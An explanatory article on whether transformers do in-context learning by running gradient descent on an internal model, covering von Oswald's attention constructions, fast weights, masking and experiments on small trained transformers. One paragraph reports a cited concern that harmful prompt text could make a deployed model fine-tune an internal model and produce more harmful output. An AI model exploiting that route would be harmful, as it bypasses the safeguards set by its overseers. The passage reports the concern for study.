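# Can a Transformer Train a Model Inside Itself? In-Context Learning as Gradient Descent and Its Memory Costs

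## In-context learning and the idea of a model trained inside a transformer

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, without any change to its parameters, the numbers set during training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named this ability in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters. The usual way to adapt a language model to a new task had been fine-tuning, which changes the parameters through further training on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put examples in GPT-3's prompt, typically 10 to 100, and left the parameters unchanged. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with more.

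A very short prompt shows the effect:

> 1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →

A language model that continues with "12" has inferred the rule, multiply by three, from two worked examples and applied it to the final input, the query. If the next prompt is "1 → 5, 2 → 10, 4 →", the same parameters should produce 20. So the network must turn examples into a rule during a forward pass, one run of the input through all its layers.

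Researchers have not settled what that something is. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one that it met in training. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theories of language models, still lists in-context learning among the phenomena that do not fit a single theoretical framework. One proposed explanation takes the word "learning" literally. It holds that, while processing the prompt, the network trains a second, much smaller model on the examples and uses that model to answer the query. To judge whether this is feasible, one needs to know what a transformer computes.

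### What a transformer computes

GPT-3 is a transformer, the type of network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is called the hidden size. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises every vector. The number of layers is the depth. The smallest GPT-3 model has 125 million parameters, a depth of 12 and a hidden size of 768. The largest has a depth of 96 and a hidden size of 12,288.

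The numbers in these vectors are activations, which the network computes anew for each input and does not use after processing it. The parameters are mostly the entries of the matrices that the layers multiply the vectors by, and they stay the same for every prompt.

Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. In attention, the layer multiplies the vector $h_j$ at each position $j$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_j = W_Q h_j$, a key $k_j = W_K h_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V h_j$. It then scores position $j$ against every position $i$ by the dot product of $j$'s query with $i$'s key, and uses the scores to take a weighted average of the values:

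$$a_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_j \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the keys. The fraction on the right is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. In a language model, the sums cover only position $j$ and the positions before it, so predictions cannot use later text. A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads, a hidden size of 512, and a further matrix to combine the heads' outputs. In the prompt above, one head at the last arrow might retrieve the 4 that precedes it while another retrieves the 3 and the 6.

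The feed-forward part treats each position separately:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector (from 512 to 2,048 numbers in the original design), the maximum replaces negative entries with zero, and $W_2$ shrinks the vector back to its old length. Each part adds its output to its input vector, so information from early layers can reach later ones.

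Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. It also multiplies activations by other activations (queries by keys, then the resulting attention weights by values), whereas the feed-forward layers' matrix products always multiply activations by fixed parameters. This lets one part of a prompt act on another much as a set of model weights would.

### A gradient step

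Neural networks ordinarily learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the model's outputs are on some training data, and the gradient of the loss collects the rates at which it rises as each weight rises. A gradient step moves every weight against its own rate:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

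Take the smallest possible model for the prompt above, $\hat{y} = wx$, with a single weight $w$ that starts at 0. Let the loss be half the average squared error on the $N = 2$ examples, $L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (wx_i - y_i)^2$. Its gradient is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (wx_i - y_i)\,x_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0-3)\cdot 1 + (0-6)\cdot 2\big] = -7.5$$

With a learning rate of 0.2, the first step takes $w$ from 0 to 1.5, and the model's prediction for the query 4 goes from 0 to 6. Each step halves the remaining distance to 12, so the next two predictions are 9 and 10.5. The learning rate has to suit the data. At $\eta = 1$, the first step overshoots to $w = 7.5$, and each later step swings further from 3.

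### The hypothesis of 2022

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proposed in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* that transformers do some in-context learning by running this kind of calculation on their own prompts, "encoding smaller models in their activations" and updating those models with each new example in the prompt. In the toy prompt, the smaller model would be $w$, stored as an activation somewhere in the network and updated during the pass.

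Two other groups proposed related ideas at about the same time. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) hypothesised that the examples in the prompt define a loss and that the forward pass lowers it by gradient-based optimisation. They studied simplified transformers and expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the boldest claim in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, which applied the idea directly to pretrained GPT models and described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

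It helps to have separate names for the two models. The simulator is the large transformer whose forward pass does the work; the internal model is the small one that it supposedly runs and trains. Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Transformer in Transformer*, spelled out what a simulator must do, all within one forward pass of its own:

1. Run the internal model on the training text and measure its loss. (With $w = 0$ the outputs are 0 and 0, where the examples have 3 and 6.)
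2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the internal model's weights. (Here, −7.5.)
3. Change the weights by a gradient step. (From 0 to 1.5.)
4. Run the changed model on the query and output the result. (An answer of 6.)

For an internal model with several layers, the gradient calculation is backpropagation, which passes error signals from the last layer back to the first. The simulator must run the internal model forwards, backwards and forwards again. Its own layers run in a fixed order, so each stage uses up some of them. A second gradient step requires more layers to repeat the first three items.

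The internal model could train on ordinary prose as well as question-and-answer pairs, by predicting each next token in the first part of a passage, and then predict the rest. Panigrahi and colleagues raise the safety concern that a user who supplies harmful text might cause a deployed model to fine-tune an internal model on it, and so produce more harmful text, without anyone changing the deployed model's parameters. They add that this concern had seemed minor while every known scheme allowed only a tiny internal model.

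### Why the internal model has to live in activations

The weight change in item 3 is the difficult step because a transformer cannot change its own parameters during a forward pass. If the internal model were stored among the simulator's parameters, the simulator could do the first run and compute the gradient, but it would have nowhere to put the new weights, so the final run would use the old ones.

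Any changes must therefore occur in the activations. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) describes the internal model's parameters as fast weights, meaning weights that change while the network processes an input, and locates them in the transformer's short-term memory.

Storing a single weight $w$ this way takes almost no space. A large internal model quickly runs out of room, because a layer's weights grow with the square of its width while each position in the simulator holds only as many activations as the hidden size. One 768-by-768 matrix, of which the smallest GPT-3 model has dozens, would fill 768 positions of a simulator with that same hidden size. The largest GPT-3 model reads at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so the vectors that pass from one of its layers to the next contain about 25 million numbers (12,288 × 2,048).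 That is a fifth of the parameter count of the smallest GPT-3 model, and those activations must also represent the prompt. The central result of Panigrahi and colleagues is therefore surprising. Their design, Transformer in Transformer, has under 2 billion parameters and fine-tunes a 125-million-parameter language model within one forward pass.

### Three claims that need different evidence

"Transformers learn in context by gradient descent" can mean that a transformer could do so, that training leads transformers to do so, or that the language models people use do so. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) objected that researchers had treated support for the first two, weaker claims as support for the third.

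To prove that a transformer can train an internal model, researchers write down a set of weights by hand and show that a transformer with those weights performs the gradient step. This construction also gives an upper bound on the number of layers and the hidden size needed. The bound matters for plausibility because if every known construction needed trillions of parameters to train a modest internal model, few people would look for one inside a real network. A construction does not show that training ever finds such weights. Akyürek and colleagues say that theirs shows what suffices to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" an algorithm.

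To show that training leads a transformer to train a model inside itself, researchers have to train transformers and examine the result. Correct answers are weak evidence because different methods can produce them. In the toy prompt, 12 could come from many gradient steps, from dividing 6 by 2 and multiplying by 4, or from a memorised times table. Stronger tests use problems on which the candidate algorithms give different answers, compare the trained weights with weights constructed to implement gradient descent, or try to read the internal model's weights out of the activations.

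The kind of training also matters. In many experiments, every training sequence is a list of example pairs from a regression problem, so training pushes the network to learn from examples. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues call this "forced" in-context learning. Their later experiments train on plain next-token prediction, which is closer to how language models are trained, though the sequences are still synthetic.

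Training can also produce different mechanisms for in-context learning. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed collection of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. When the collection was small, the network memorised the chains and used the prompt to identify which one had produced it. When the collection was large, the network estimated the next state from what had followed the current state earlier in the prompt, which also worked on chains it had not been trained on. At intermediate sizes, it first estimated from the prompt in this way and later switched to memorising. The same small architecture could therefore both recognise an old task and work out a new one, the two possibilities that Brown and colleagues left open.

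Papers on this claim often use the term mesa-optimisation. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined it in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) for the case where training produces a model that itself runs an optimisation algorithm. They stress that this depends on a system's internal structure, not its input-output behaviour, which is another reason matching predictions are not enough evidence. The term does not imply a separate agent inside the network, since a least-squares fit to a few numbers in the prompt can count.

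Evidence that language models train a model internally has to come from models that learned from natural text. Shen and colleagues point out that such text isn't neatly arranged as input-output pairs from one family of tasks, so a transformer trained on regression prompts may be a poor guide. They also propose a strict behavioural test. If in-context learning is equivalent to some training procedure, the original model with the examples in its prompt must give the same output as a model trained on those examples and shown only the query. This must hold for any examples and any query from the task, so one clear mismatch rules out that procedure. A match would be encouraging but would not establish the internal mechanism, for the reason Hubinger and colleagues give.

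Early comparisons on real models gave mixed results. Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with a restricted form of fine-tuning in GPT models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and took the similarities as support for their account. Shen and colleagues, working mainly with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, found that the two procedures changed the model's outputs differently, and they consider the equivalence an open hypothesis.

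## How one attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent

A single attention head, without softmax or a feed-forward layer after it, can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in a prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues prove this in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* by writing down the head's matrices. Akyürek and colleagues' construction is much larger because it stores the internal model's weights explicitly, which the single head never does. It uses eight layers of four heads for the same step, according to *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (Ding, Levinboim and colleagues, 2023).

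### Moving the labels instead of the weights

The internal model is linear regression, a vector version of the $\hat{y} = wx$ used earlier. It multiplies an input vector $x$ by a matrix $W$, which has a single row if the output is one number. Its loss on $N$ examples is

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|Wx_i - y_i\|^2$$

and a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $W$ by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,\nabla_W L(W) = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - Wx_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

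Each term in this sum is an outer product, a column vector times a row vector, which gives a matrix. The column is the example's residual (the part of the label the model doesn't yet predict), and the row is the example's input.

Now apply the weight change to some new input $x$:

$$\Delta W\,x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - Wx_i)\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

We can now compute how much the step changes the prediction for $x$ without forming the matrix $\Delta W$. We take the dot product of $x$ with each example's input, multiply it by that example's residual, and add up the results. This is attention with raw dot products as the weights, where $x$ supplies the query, the example inputs are the keys, and the residuals are the values. The identity holds for any linear layer that learns by gradient descent. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses it to trace how much each training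 example contributes to a network's later predictions.

The transformer still has to store the result of the step in its activations. Von Oswald and colleagues find a place for it by rearranging the loss after the step:

$$L(W + \Delta W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|Wx_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)\|^2$$

Squared error depends only on the gap between prediction and label, so raising a prediction by some amount has the same effect as lowering the label by that amount. One can therefore replace each label $y_i$ with $y_i - \Delta W x_i$ instead of adding $\Delta W$ to $W$. The next gradient is also the same either way. The labels are part of the prompt, so they are already in the activations.

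### The matrices

Suppose that each example occupies one token, $h_j = (x_j, y_j)$, with the input in the first entries and the label in the last. Linear attention, meaning attention without the softmax, updates the tokens by

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + P\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,(k_i \cdot q_j)$$

where $P$ is the matrix that ordinarily combines the heads' outputs. Proposition 1 of von Oswald and colleagues uses these weights:

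$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W_0 & -I\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\,I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $W_0$ holds the internal model's starting weights. The key and query matrices keep the input and drop the label, so the score between two tokens is $x_i \cdot x_j$. The value matrix computes $W_0x_i - y_i$, the residual with its sign reversed, and places it in the label entry. The layer therefore leaves every $x_j$ unchanged and changes every $y_j$ to $y_j - \Delta W x_j$, as the rearranged loss requires.

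The token that holds the test input $x_q$ has no label. Its last entry starts at $-W_0x_q$, which is zero if the starting weights are zero, and the same update changes it to $-(W_0 + \Delta W)x_q$. The transformer's final projection can multiply this by −1 to give the updated model's prediction.

Other matrices also work. The output depends only on the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^{\top}W_Q$, so doubling the first and halving the second leaves it unchanged. Replacing the identity block in $W_K^{\top}W_Q$ with another matrix $\Gamma$ turns the scores into $x_i^{\top}\Gamma x_j$ and the step into preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix scales the step by different amounts in different directions. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves a general version, with a separate $\Gamma$ in each layer and arbitrary starting weights.

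### A worked example

Suppose there are two examples, $x_1 = (1,0)$ with label 2 and $x_2 = (0,1)$ with label −1. The weights start at $W = 0$, the learning rate is 1, and the test input is $(1,1)$.

By ordinary gradient descent, the residuals are the labels themselves, so

$$\Delta W = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,2\cdot(1,0) + (-1)\cdot(0,1)\,\big] = (1,\,-0.5)$$

and the prediction for $(1,1)$ is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

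By attention, the test input's dot product with each example input is 1. The residuals times $\eta/N = \tfrac12$ give values of 1 and −0.5. The weighted sum is $1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot(-0.5) = 0.5$, the same number, and the pair $(1, -0.5)$ never had to appear as a set of weights. (The construction carries the sum with a minus sign until the end.)

Meanwhile, the same layer has changed the two labels from 2 and −1 to 1 and −0.5. A second layer with identical matrices treats these as the labels of a fresh problem and takes another step:

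| | Label entry, example 1 | Label entry, example 2 | Label entry, test token | Equivalent weights | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | −1 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 |
| After layer 2 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 | (1.5, −0.75) | 0.75 |
| Exact fit | 0 | 0 | −1 | (2, −1) | 1 |

The table includes the "equivalent weights" column only to help the reader. The transformer computes just the three columns to its left, and those entries contain all the learning.

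One gradient descent step from zero is a crude but reasonable way to fit a line. With $\eta = 1$, it estimates the weights by averaging $y_i x_i$ over the examples. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) uses this estimate as one of its baselines. For inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution, the average approaches the true weights as the number of examples grows, though least squares needs far fewer examples to get as close.

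### The older idea of fast weights

Von Oswald and colleagues build on an equivalence that Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, had already set out. Without a softmax, one can regroup the attention sum:

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\,q$$

The left side compares the query with every key. The right side adds up the outer products of values and keys into one matrix, then multiplies the query by it. That matrix is a set of fast weights that starts at zero, and each new token adds $v_i k_i^{\top}$ to it. Schmidhuber proposed such a system in the early 1990s. In it, a slow network learns by ordinary gradient descent and changes the weights of a fast network by adding outer products as the input arrives.

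The order of multiplication in linear attention determines whether a program ever stores the internal model's weights, but it doesn't change the output. A program that computes linear attention as a running sum holds the matrix $\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$ in memory, while one that computes the scores first never does.

The equivalence holds for every linear attention layer, so it isn't enough to show that a layer learns by gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues use example inputs as keys and residuals as values, which makes the fast-weight matrix a gradient step on a regression loss. With other keys and values, the matrix just stores associations.

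Such a store has a limit. Schlag and colleagues point out that keys with $d$ entries allow at most $d$ mutually perpendicular keys, so any further association interferes with the earlier ones at retrieval. Their remedy changes the layer itself. Before writing a new pair, it looks up what the matrix currently returns for that key and writes only a correction:

$$W \leftarrow W + \beta\,(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}$$

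This is the delta rule, a learning rule from 1960 that amounts to a gradient step on the squared error of one example with learning rate $\beta$. In the worked example with $\beta = 1$, the first example sets the weights to (2, 0) and the second sets them to (2, −1). One pass gives the exact fit because the two inputs are perpendicular and have length 1. Plain linear attention can't look anything up before it writes. The construction of von Oswald and colleagues keeps this plain form and makes corrections by stacking layers.

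### One layer for each step

Stacking $K$ copies of the layer gives $K$ gradient steps. Ding and colleagues find it "unnatural" to describe the labels as moving, since machine learning normally holds the labels fixed and moves the weights, and they prove the multi-layer result in terms of changing weights. If the starting weights are zero, then after $l$ layers the last entry of each example token is the residual $y_j - w^{(l)}x_j$, where $w^{(l)}$ is the result of $l$ ordinary gradient steps. The residuals shrink towards zero as the fit improves.

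How fast they shrink depends on the inputs. If $X$ is the matrix with the example inputs as its columns and $w^*$ is the least-squares fit, then

$$w^{(l)} - w^* = \big(w^{(l-1)} - w^*\big)\Big(I - \frac{\eta}{N}XX^{\top}\Big)$$

In the worked example $XX^{\top}$ is the identity, so each layer halves the distance to the exact answer, and ten layers would give 0.999. If the second input were $(0, 0.1)$ rather than $(0, 1)$, each layer would remove only 0.5% of the error in the second weight. Halving that error would take almost 140 layers, more than the 96 in the largest GPT-3 model. A larger learning rate would help, but raising it more than fourfold would make the first weight diverge. A construction that uses one layer per step therefore can't handle many badly scaled directions, which is a reason to expect preconditioning in any trained transformer that works this way.

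Linear attention can also implement regression methods other than gradient descent. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives weights with which a masked linear-attention transformer directly computes the least-squares formula for simple linear regression.

### Nonlinear tasks

A linear internal model can't learn much by itself. Proposition 2 of von Oswald and colleagues extends the result by placing a feed-forward layer before the attention layer. If the feed-forward layer replaces each input $x_i$ with features $m(x_i)$ and leaves the labels alone, the attention layer takes a gradient step on

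$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|W m(x_i) - y_i\|^2$$

The fit is still linear in $W$, but the prediction can be a nonlinear function of $x$.

In the prompt "1 → 1, −1 → 1, −2 →", the rule is to take the absolute value. For the model $\hat{y} = wx$ starting from $w = 0$, the gradient step is $\tfrac12[1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot(-1)] = 0$, so $w$ stays at zero. A feed-forward layer with one hidden unit can turn $x$ into $|x|$ by adding $2\max(0, -x)$. Both examples then have input 1, the query has input 2, and one gradient step gives the correct prediction, $\tfrac12[1\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 2] = 2$.

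The function $m$ is part of the transformer's fixed parameters, so ordinary training has to produce features that suit the tasks. The prompt adjusts only the linear map on top of those features. An internal model whose hidden layers also learn from the prompt would need backpropagation, which Proposition 2 doesn't provide. Real feed-forward layers also process the whole token, including the label. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest using the feed-forward part only in the first block when stacking several steps.

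The one-layer case can also be described without gradients, as kernel smoothing, which statisticians have used since the 1960s. With $W_0 = 0$, the layer outputs a sum of the labels, each weighted by $m(x_i)\cdot m(x)$, which measures how similar that example is to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues accept that the two descriptions coincide for a single layer. They argue for the gradient view because it also covers deeper networks, where later layers correct the errors of earlier ones, which a single similarity-weighted sum does not do.

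### When inputs and labels are separate tokens

So far each token has held an input together with its label. In a real prompt, inputs and labels are separate tokens, as in "(1,0), 2, (0,1), −1, (1,1)", and the construction then does nothing. A token with only an input has a value of zero (if $W_0 = 0$), and a token with only a label has a key of zero, so every product in the attention sum is zero and the prediction stays at 0.

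Proposition 3 adds an earlier attention layer that puts the pairs together. Each token carries a positional encoding, extra entries that mark its position with a single 1 in a different slot for each position. The layer's query shifts this mark by one place, so it matches only the next token's key. The value then copies the next token's label into the entries that held the positional encoding. Label tokens also copy from the token after them, which produces mismatched pairs that a second head can set to zero.

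Von Oswald and colleagues state this for both linear and softmax attention, but the softmax version also needs its scores scaled up. The scores are 1 for the right token and 0 for the rest, so a softmax over five tokens puts only 40% of the weight on the right one. Multiplying the scores by ten raises this to 99.98%, and larger multipliers can bring the copy as close to exact as needed, though never make it exact.

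The construction as written also requires attending to the next position, which the causal mask in a language model forbids. It would work if each label token instead fetched the input before it. Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of In-Context Learning in Shallow Transformers with Unstructured Data*, studied inputs and labels as separate tokens under such a mask. They found that two attention layers can learn from the prompt and that positional encodings help match inputs to labels.

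Copying uses one layer, so a network of $K$ layers can carry out at most $K - 1$ steps of gradient descent. The same operation would turn ordinary text into training data by pairing each token with the next.

### Putting the softmax back

The softmax makes the attention weights positive and forces them to add up to one, but a gradient step requires neither. In the worked example, the softmax turns the scores of 1 and 1 into weights of one half each, so the head outputs the average of the labels 2 and −1. That average is 0.5, which happens to match the gradient step's prediction. For the test inputs $(-1,-1)$ and $(2,2)$, the two scores are again equal, so the softmax head still outputs 0.5, while the gradient step predicts −0.5 and 1, respectively.

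Two heads can partly fix this. For small scores $s$, $\exp(s)$ is close to $1 + s$, so a softmax head computes roughly the desired sum plus an unwanted constant. A second head with the opposite sign on its scores computes roughly the constant minus the desired sum. Subtracting the second head from the first removes the constant. Von Oswald and colleagues' derivation treats the two softmax denominators as equal, which holds only if the scores average to zero. The scores in the two-example prompt don't, and for $(1,1)$ the subtraction leaves exactly 0. Adding the mirrored examples $(-1,0)$ with label −2 and $(0,-1)$ with label 1 centres the inputs, and the pair of heads then gives answers with the right signs. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) calls this operation a debiased gradient step and reports that training produces such pairs of positive and negative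 heads.

Softmax attention also gets closer to linear attention as prompts get longer. With infinitely many Gaussian tokens of mean zero, softmax attention is a linear function of the query. In *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, Boursier and Boyer (2025) bound the error for finite prompts. The bound shrinks as the prompt grows, at a rate that depends on the dimension and the attention matrices. This supports using linear attention as an approximation for long prompts of well-behaved random inputs, but gives less support for prompts with only a few examples in English.

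Softmax has the advantage of adjusting to the length of the prompt automatically, whereas the construction fixes the number of examples in its parameters through the factor $\eta/N$. If the prompt in the worked example listed each example four times, the layers would still multiply by one half, and the prediction would alternate between 2 and 0 forever. He and colleagues give the lack of this adjustment as one reason linear attention generalises poorly to longer sequences.

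The construction also omits layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales each token vector. Von Oswald and colleagues argue that layer normalisation discards some of the information about inputs and labels that the gradient descent step needs.

### Which tokens may attend to which

Proposition 1 computes keys and values from the examples only, and must exclude the test token because its last entry isn't a label. With one layer and $W_0 = 0$, including it would make no difference, since that entry is zero. Von Oswald and colleagues say the restriction can also be dropped if the starting weights are close to zero. With non-zero starting weights, the test token would add a false example with residual $-2W_0x_q$, and the output would no longer be linear in $x_q$.

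Ding and colleagues noticed that starting from zero weights doesn't keep the test token from affecting the updates in deeper networks. After layer 1 of the worked example, the test token's last entry is −0.5. If the second layer uses this as a label, the prediction after two layers is 0.25 instead of 0.75. Later papers therefore explicitly prevent attention to test tokens. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) limits attention to the example tokens. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) uses a mask that excludes test tokens as keys. It also gives labelled and test tokens opposite signs, so that labelled tokens hold residuals while test tokens accumulate the prediction directly.

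The mask in a language model is stricter, since it also hides later examples from earlier ones. This is harmless in a single layer, because the query comes last and can attend to every example with its original label. It matters from the second layer on, because the previous layers have corrected each example's label using a different amount of data. Ding and colleagues show that each position then has its own weight vector, and that with more layers these vectors approach the path of online gradient descent, which handles the examples one at a time. Each update has a step size that makes the model fit the newest example exactly.

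With noisy labels, the masked network's result depends on the order of the examples. For "1 → 2, 1 → 4", least squares gives a weight of 3, but the masked network approaches 4, or 2 if the examples are reversed. Ding and colleagues found that the mask also increases error when there is no noise. They ran the constructed weights on noiseless problems with 16 input dimensions and 40 examples. When all the examples could attend to one another, the error on test inputs kept falling with depth, but with the language-model mask it stayed above 0.1. Even with unlimited layers and centred inputs, the masked network needed more than 100 examples to bring the error below 0.01.

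Other algorithms may suit the causal mask better. *Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (2024) replaces ordinary gradient descent with a causal version in which each position's estimate uses only earlier positions. The paper aims to show that this version predicts accurately once the context is long enough.

### Why the loss has to be squared error

Shifting a label has the same effect as shifting a prediction only because squared error depends only on the difference between them. Classification usually uses a different loss. One example is logistic regression, which von Oswald and colleagues did not analyse. It passes $Wx$ through a curve $\sigma$ to get a probability, and the residual is $y - \sigma(Wx)$. The gradient is still a sum of outer products of residuals and inputs, so one step from zero works much as before, with each value equal to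 $y_i - \tfrac12$. After that step, the new residual is no longer the old one minus a linear correction, so a single label entry is not enough to track it. A token could store the label and the running score $Wx$ separately, and a feed-forward layer could recompute the residual before each attention layer, but that is a larger construction than Proposition 1.

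## What small transformers trained on regression compute

Proposition 1 gives weights that perform a gradient step, but training only lowers prediction error and may produce weights that do something else. When researchers train small transformers on prompts of regression examples, the result depends heavily on the architecture. A single layer of linear attention learns almost exactly the weights in Proposition 1, while deeper networks learn a faster method than plain gradient descent.

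### Regression with a standard transformer

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* trained a GPT-2-type transformer with 12 layers, eight heads, a hidden size of 256 and 9.5 million parameters. Each prompt used a new weight vector $w$ and new inputs, all drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution in 20 dimensions. The labels were $w \cdot x$ without noise, and the network was trained to predict each label from the pairs before it. Training ran for 500,000 steps and used 32 million different weight vectors.

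The errors are scaled so that always guessing zero gives an error of 1. After 20 examples, just enough for least squares to find $w$ exactly, the transformer's error was 0.02. After 40 examples it was 0.0006. Memorisation can't explain this, because even the best of the 32 million training vectors would give an error of about 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 weight vectors did about as well, although the best of those would give an error of about 0.5.

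A single gradient step can't explain it either. For standard Gaussian inputs, one step from zero with the best possible learning rate leaves an average error of

$$\frac{d+1}{n+d+1}$$

on the same scale, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of examples. With 20 dimensions and 40 examples that is 0.34, more than 500 times the transformer's error.

The same architecture also learned other families of functions when trained from scratch on each. On decision trees, it reached an error of 0.12 after 100 examples, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-learning program. The comparison somewhat favors the transformer because it had trained on trees from the same distribution and XGBoost had not.

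The most suggestive evidence for an internal model comes from tests where the target functions were two-layer neural networks with random weights, 100 hidden units and ReLU activations (which replace negative numbers with zero). After 100 examples, the transformer's error was 0.17, the same as that of a network with the target's architecture trained on those examples with Adam, a gradient-based optimiser.

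The equal errors don't show that the transformer trains a two-layer network inside itself. The target has 2,100 weights, too many for 100 examples to determine, and two learners can make different mistakes with the same average error. A second result is slightly stronger evidence. Without further training, the same transformer could learn linear functions from its prompt, with errors of 0.34, 0.05 and 0.01 after 20, 50 and 100 examples. The trained two-layer network had errors of 0.37, 0.04 and 0.003. Both needed far more examples than least squares, which needs only 20. They share this weakness, but the evidence is still only a match between average errors.

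### One trained layer beside one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues ran a stricter test, using a transformer small enough to compare its trained weights directly with the hand-written ones. They trained one head of linear attention on prompts with 10 noiseless examples in 10 dimensions, with each token holding an input and its label. As a control, they used a layer with the weights from Proposition 1 and a learning rate tuned on 10,000 tasks.

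The output of such a layer is linear in the test input, so its derivative with respect to that input is the internal model's weight vector. The researchers could therefore compare the internal weight vectors of the trained and hand-written layers, as well as their predictions. Over 10,000 new tasks, the two layers agreed almost perfectly on both.

The researchers also corrected the two layers' matrices for their arbitrary scale, then averaged them. The averaged layer had the same loss as the two original layers, which would be unexpected if they computed their answers in different ways. The corrected matrices also look similar when plotted.

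They then gave both layers larger inputs than any in training, and both losses rose by the same amount. This shared failure is good evidence, because gradient descent with a learning rate tuned for small inputs should overshoot on large ones. When the researchers applied each layer repeatedly, both losses soon diverged, but when they multiplied each update by 0.75, both fell steadily over 50 rounds.

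The trained layer matched gradient descent only when it was trained on enough different tasks. A layer trained on a fixed set of 128 tasks did not align with gradient descent, while one trained on several thousand aligned almost perfectly. Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain experiments showed a similar dependence on the number of training tasks.

### Why a single layer has little choice

Theorists have since shown that, for one layer of linear attention, this outcome is the best available. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, considered Gaussian inputs with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the inputs vary in each direction. They proved that one step of preconditioned gradient descent minimises the average training loss. In a direction where the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$, the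 preconditioner multiplies the step by

$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

If every variance is 1, this is the same number, $n/(n+d+1)$, in all directions, and the layer takes a plain gradient step with that learning rate. If the variances differ, a plain step from zero gives a distorted estimate of $w$, because it averages $y_i x_i$, and that average tends to $\Sigma w$ instead of $w$. For a coordinate with variance 0.01, the estimated weight would be about 1% of the correct one, however long the prompt. With long prompts, the preconditioner is close to $\Sigma^{-1}$, which corrects the distortion. With short prompts, the second term in the denominator shrinks the step so that it doesn't amplify directions where the prompt has little data.

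Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved a similar result for noisy labels in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*. The best possible predictor for this task is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Up to a constant, the training loss equals the average squared distance between the layer's implied weights and the ridge weights, so training moves the layer towards ridge regression. But ridge regression requires inverting a matrix made from the prompt, and one layer of linear attention can only multiply its inputs together a fixed number of times and add the results. Of the predictors that such a layer can compute, one step of gradient descent comes closest to ridge regression.

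The same proof technique covers nonlinear targets, including random neural networks of any depth, and the best single layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression loss. The 12-layer transformer's success on neural-network targets must therefore come from components that this layer lacks.

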